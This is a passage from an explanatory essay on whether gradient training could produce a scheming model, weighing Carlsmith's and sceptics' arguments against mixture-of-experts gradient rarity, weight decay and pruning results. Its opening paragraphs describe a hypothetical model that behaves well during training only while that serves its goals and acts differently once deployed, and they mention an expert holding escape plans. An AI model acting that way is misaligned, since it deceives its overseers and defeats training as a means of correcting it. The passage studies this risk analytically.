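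Within a single text, attention serves as memory, because later tokens can read what the network computed at earlier ones. Between texts, an ordinary network keeps only its parameters, which it can't write to directly because only gradient updates change them. Carlsmith points out that a conclusion stored in the parameters takes up space, which reduces what the schemer saved by having a simple goal. Training might also keep the conclusion, "do well in training", and lose the goal that led to it, because the conclusion is what produces the good results. The model would then want to do well in training for its own sake and would no longer be a schemer.

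Other sceptics doubt that training would build the reasoning at all. A network's data shapes what it stores. A network trained on French texts learns French, and nobody finds elaborate mechanisms in it that none of those texts used. A mechanism that had no effect until deployment would receive no gradient during training. The sceptics add that transformers can't multiply long numbers in a single pass, although better multiplication would directly improve their predictions. A long chain of strategic reasoning therefore seems even less likely to develop within a single pass.

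Defenders of the worry answer that deciding to behave well takes perhaps half a dozen steps, far fewer than multiplying two five-digit numbers. Their more important answer is that the model would use the relevant computation regularly. A model that plans towards goals does so throughout training, and the same planning could produce good behaviour while that serves its goals and different behaviour once it doesn't. On this account, a new input to planning the model already uses would be enough to produce dangerous behaviour.

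The objection about unused machinery applies to a separate part that runs only when an opportunity appears, but hardly at all to general planning that the model already uses. In a Mixture-of-Experts model, an expert that held only escape plans would get no training signal, while planning in the widely used experts would get plenty, whatever it might later be used for.

### Few gradients for rare work

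Even when compute costs nothing, a rarely used part of the network has to be learned, and this may be the larger obstacle. He and colleagues write the average gradient for routed expert *i* as

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} \mathcal{L} = p_i \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[ Z_i \mid i \text{ runs} \bigr]$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that the expert runs on a token and $Z_i$ is the gradient it receives when it does. An expert that runs on 0.1% of tokens therefore gets a thousandth of the signal it would get if it always ran. Luck rarely makes up the difference. They show that if an expert should run 1,000 times, the chance of its running fewer than 900 times is at most $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, and large excesses are unlikely for similar reasons.

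Even a computation needed for only one token in 1,000 comes up often in a large training run. The model that Sarkar's formula picked for 256 GPUs would train on 1.42 trillion tokens, about 2.1 million per step. Such a computation would come up about 2,100 times per step and 1.4 billion times in all, so its gradient would be small but almost never absent.

Small gradients needn't mean slow learning either. Adam, the usual training rule, divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its typical size plus a small constant ε, often 10⁻⁸. A parameter whose gradient is steadily 10⁻⁵ moves at 99.9% of full speed. If the gradient is a thousand times smaller, the parameter moves at half speed, because ε is as large as the gradient. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar threshold in small networks, in which a neuron stops contributing when its share of the gradient is small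 compared with ε or with weight decay, the standard penalty that shrinks parameters. Training rules that rebalance the neurons kept them all in use. So the size of a circuit in a finished network reflects the training rule as well as the task, and a rare computation that is lost under one rule could survive under another.

### Weight decay as rent

Unlike a penalty on compute, weight decay applies at every training step, whether or not the computation runs. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) describes a layer as a database of everything it has learned. Each step multiplies every stored entry by 1 − γ and adds new ones, so an entry that nothing renews fades. With γ = 10⁻⁵, such an entry halves in about 69,000 steps, and 0.1% of it is left after 680,000.

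A toy model shows how this interacts with rarity. Let *a* be the strength with which the network applies some computation, from 0 to 1. The error on a token that needs it is $\tfrac12(1-a)^2$, a share *q* of tokens need it, and decay adds $\tfrac12 d a^2$. The total is smallest at

$$a = \frac{q}{q + d}$$

With *d* = 0.001, a computation reaches 99.6% of full strength if a quarter of tokens need it, 91% if 1% do, 50% if 0.1% do, and 9% if 0.01% do. Rarity cancelled out of the compute penalty, but decay weakens a computation more the less often the network uses it. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) offers a similar rule, which it labels heuristic, that a circuit dies when the curvature of the loss in its direction falls below the weight decay. In the toy model that curvature is *q*, so the threshold is *q* = *d*, where the computation has half its full strength.

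This pressure resembles a simplicity prior more than a speed prior, since it penalises what the network stores, not how long it runs. It can even favour general procedures over narrow ones. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) compares a circuit that memorises answers with one that computes them. Memorising more examples needs larger parameters, while the general circuit handles new examples without growing. Weight decay therefore favours the general circuit beyond a critical amount of training data, and the theory predicts that this amount doesn't depend on how strong the decay is. A general procedure shared by many tasks easily passes the critical amount, but one used in only a handful of training examples may not, and then memorising those few answers takes smaller parameters.

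Evidence from trained networks suggests that rare computations are less fragile than the toy model implies. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed weights from language models in three families and checked which internal features remained. The features that fired least often survived far better than the most frequent ones. The paper suggests that common features share many weights with one another, so any removal damages them, while a rare feature depends on a few weights of its own. However, the comparison covers only features that made it through training, not those that decay had erased by then.

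He and colleagues found something similar with whole experts. Keeping only the 24 most-used of gpt-oss-20b's 32 experts in each layer, still with four running per token, cut average accuracy on the maths tests from 77.9% to 64.5%. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, keeping 48 of 64 cut it from 79.7% to 69.4%. The least-used experts had evidently learned things that mattered, perhaps partly because load balancing gives every expert some tokens to learn from.

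### Rare work in an always-active expert

A shared expert runs on every token, so it avoids the loss of training signal that routing causes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) found that the most frequently activated experts were all shared ones, which is almost true by definition, and suggested that steady activity in training makes them develop differently from routed experts. He et al. applied the same idea to fine-tuning existing models. They picked two experts per layer to run on every token, with a weight still set by the router, so that these experts would get a gradient from every example. After training on one set of maths problems, gpt-oss-20b averaged 81.7% on seven tests, against 80.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite averaged 73.1% against 65.3%. These gains can't be attributed to the always-active pair alone, because the method also steers other experts towards inactivity.

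For a rare computation, the gain from a shared expert is smaller than the formula with $p_i$ suggests. If one token in 1,000 needs some reasoning, the model can learn that reasoning only from those tokens, whichever expert holds it. A shared expert helps when the router makes mistakes. If the router sends 60% of the relevant tokens to the right expert, that expert learns from 0.06% of all tokens, while a shared expert would learn from the full 0.1%. But more common computations also compete for the shared expert's parameters.

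A shared expert also runs in full on every token, even if few tokens need the reasoning it has learned. A penalty on active compute would therefore push rarely used reasoning out of the shared experts and into routed ones, where it is harder to learn. A fixed top-k does not create this pressure, because the shared expert runs anyway, and reasoning that fits into its spare capacity adds no computation on any token.
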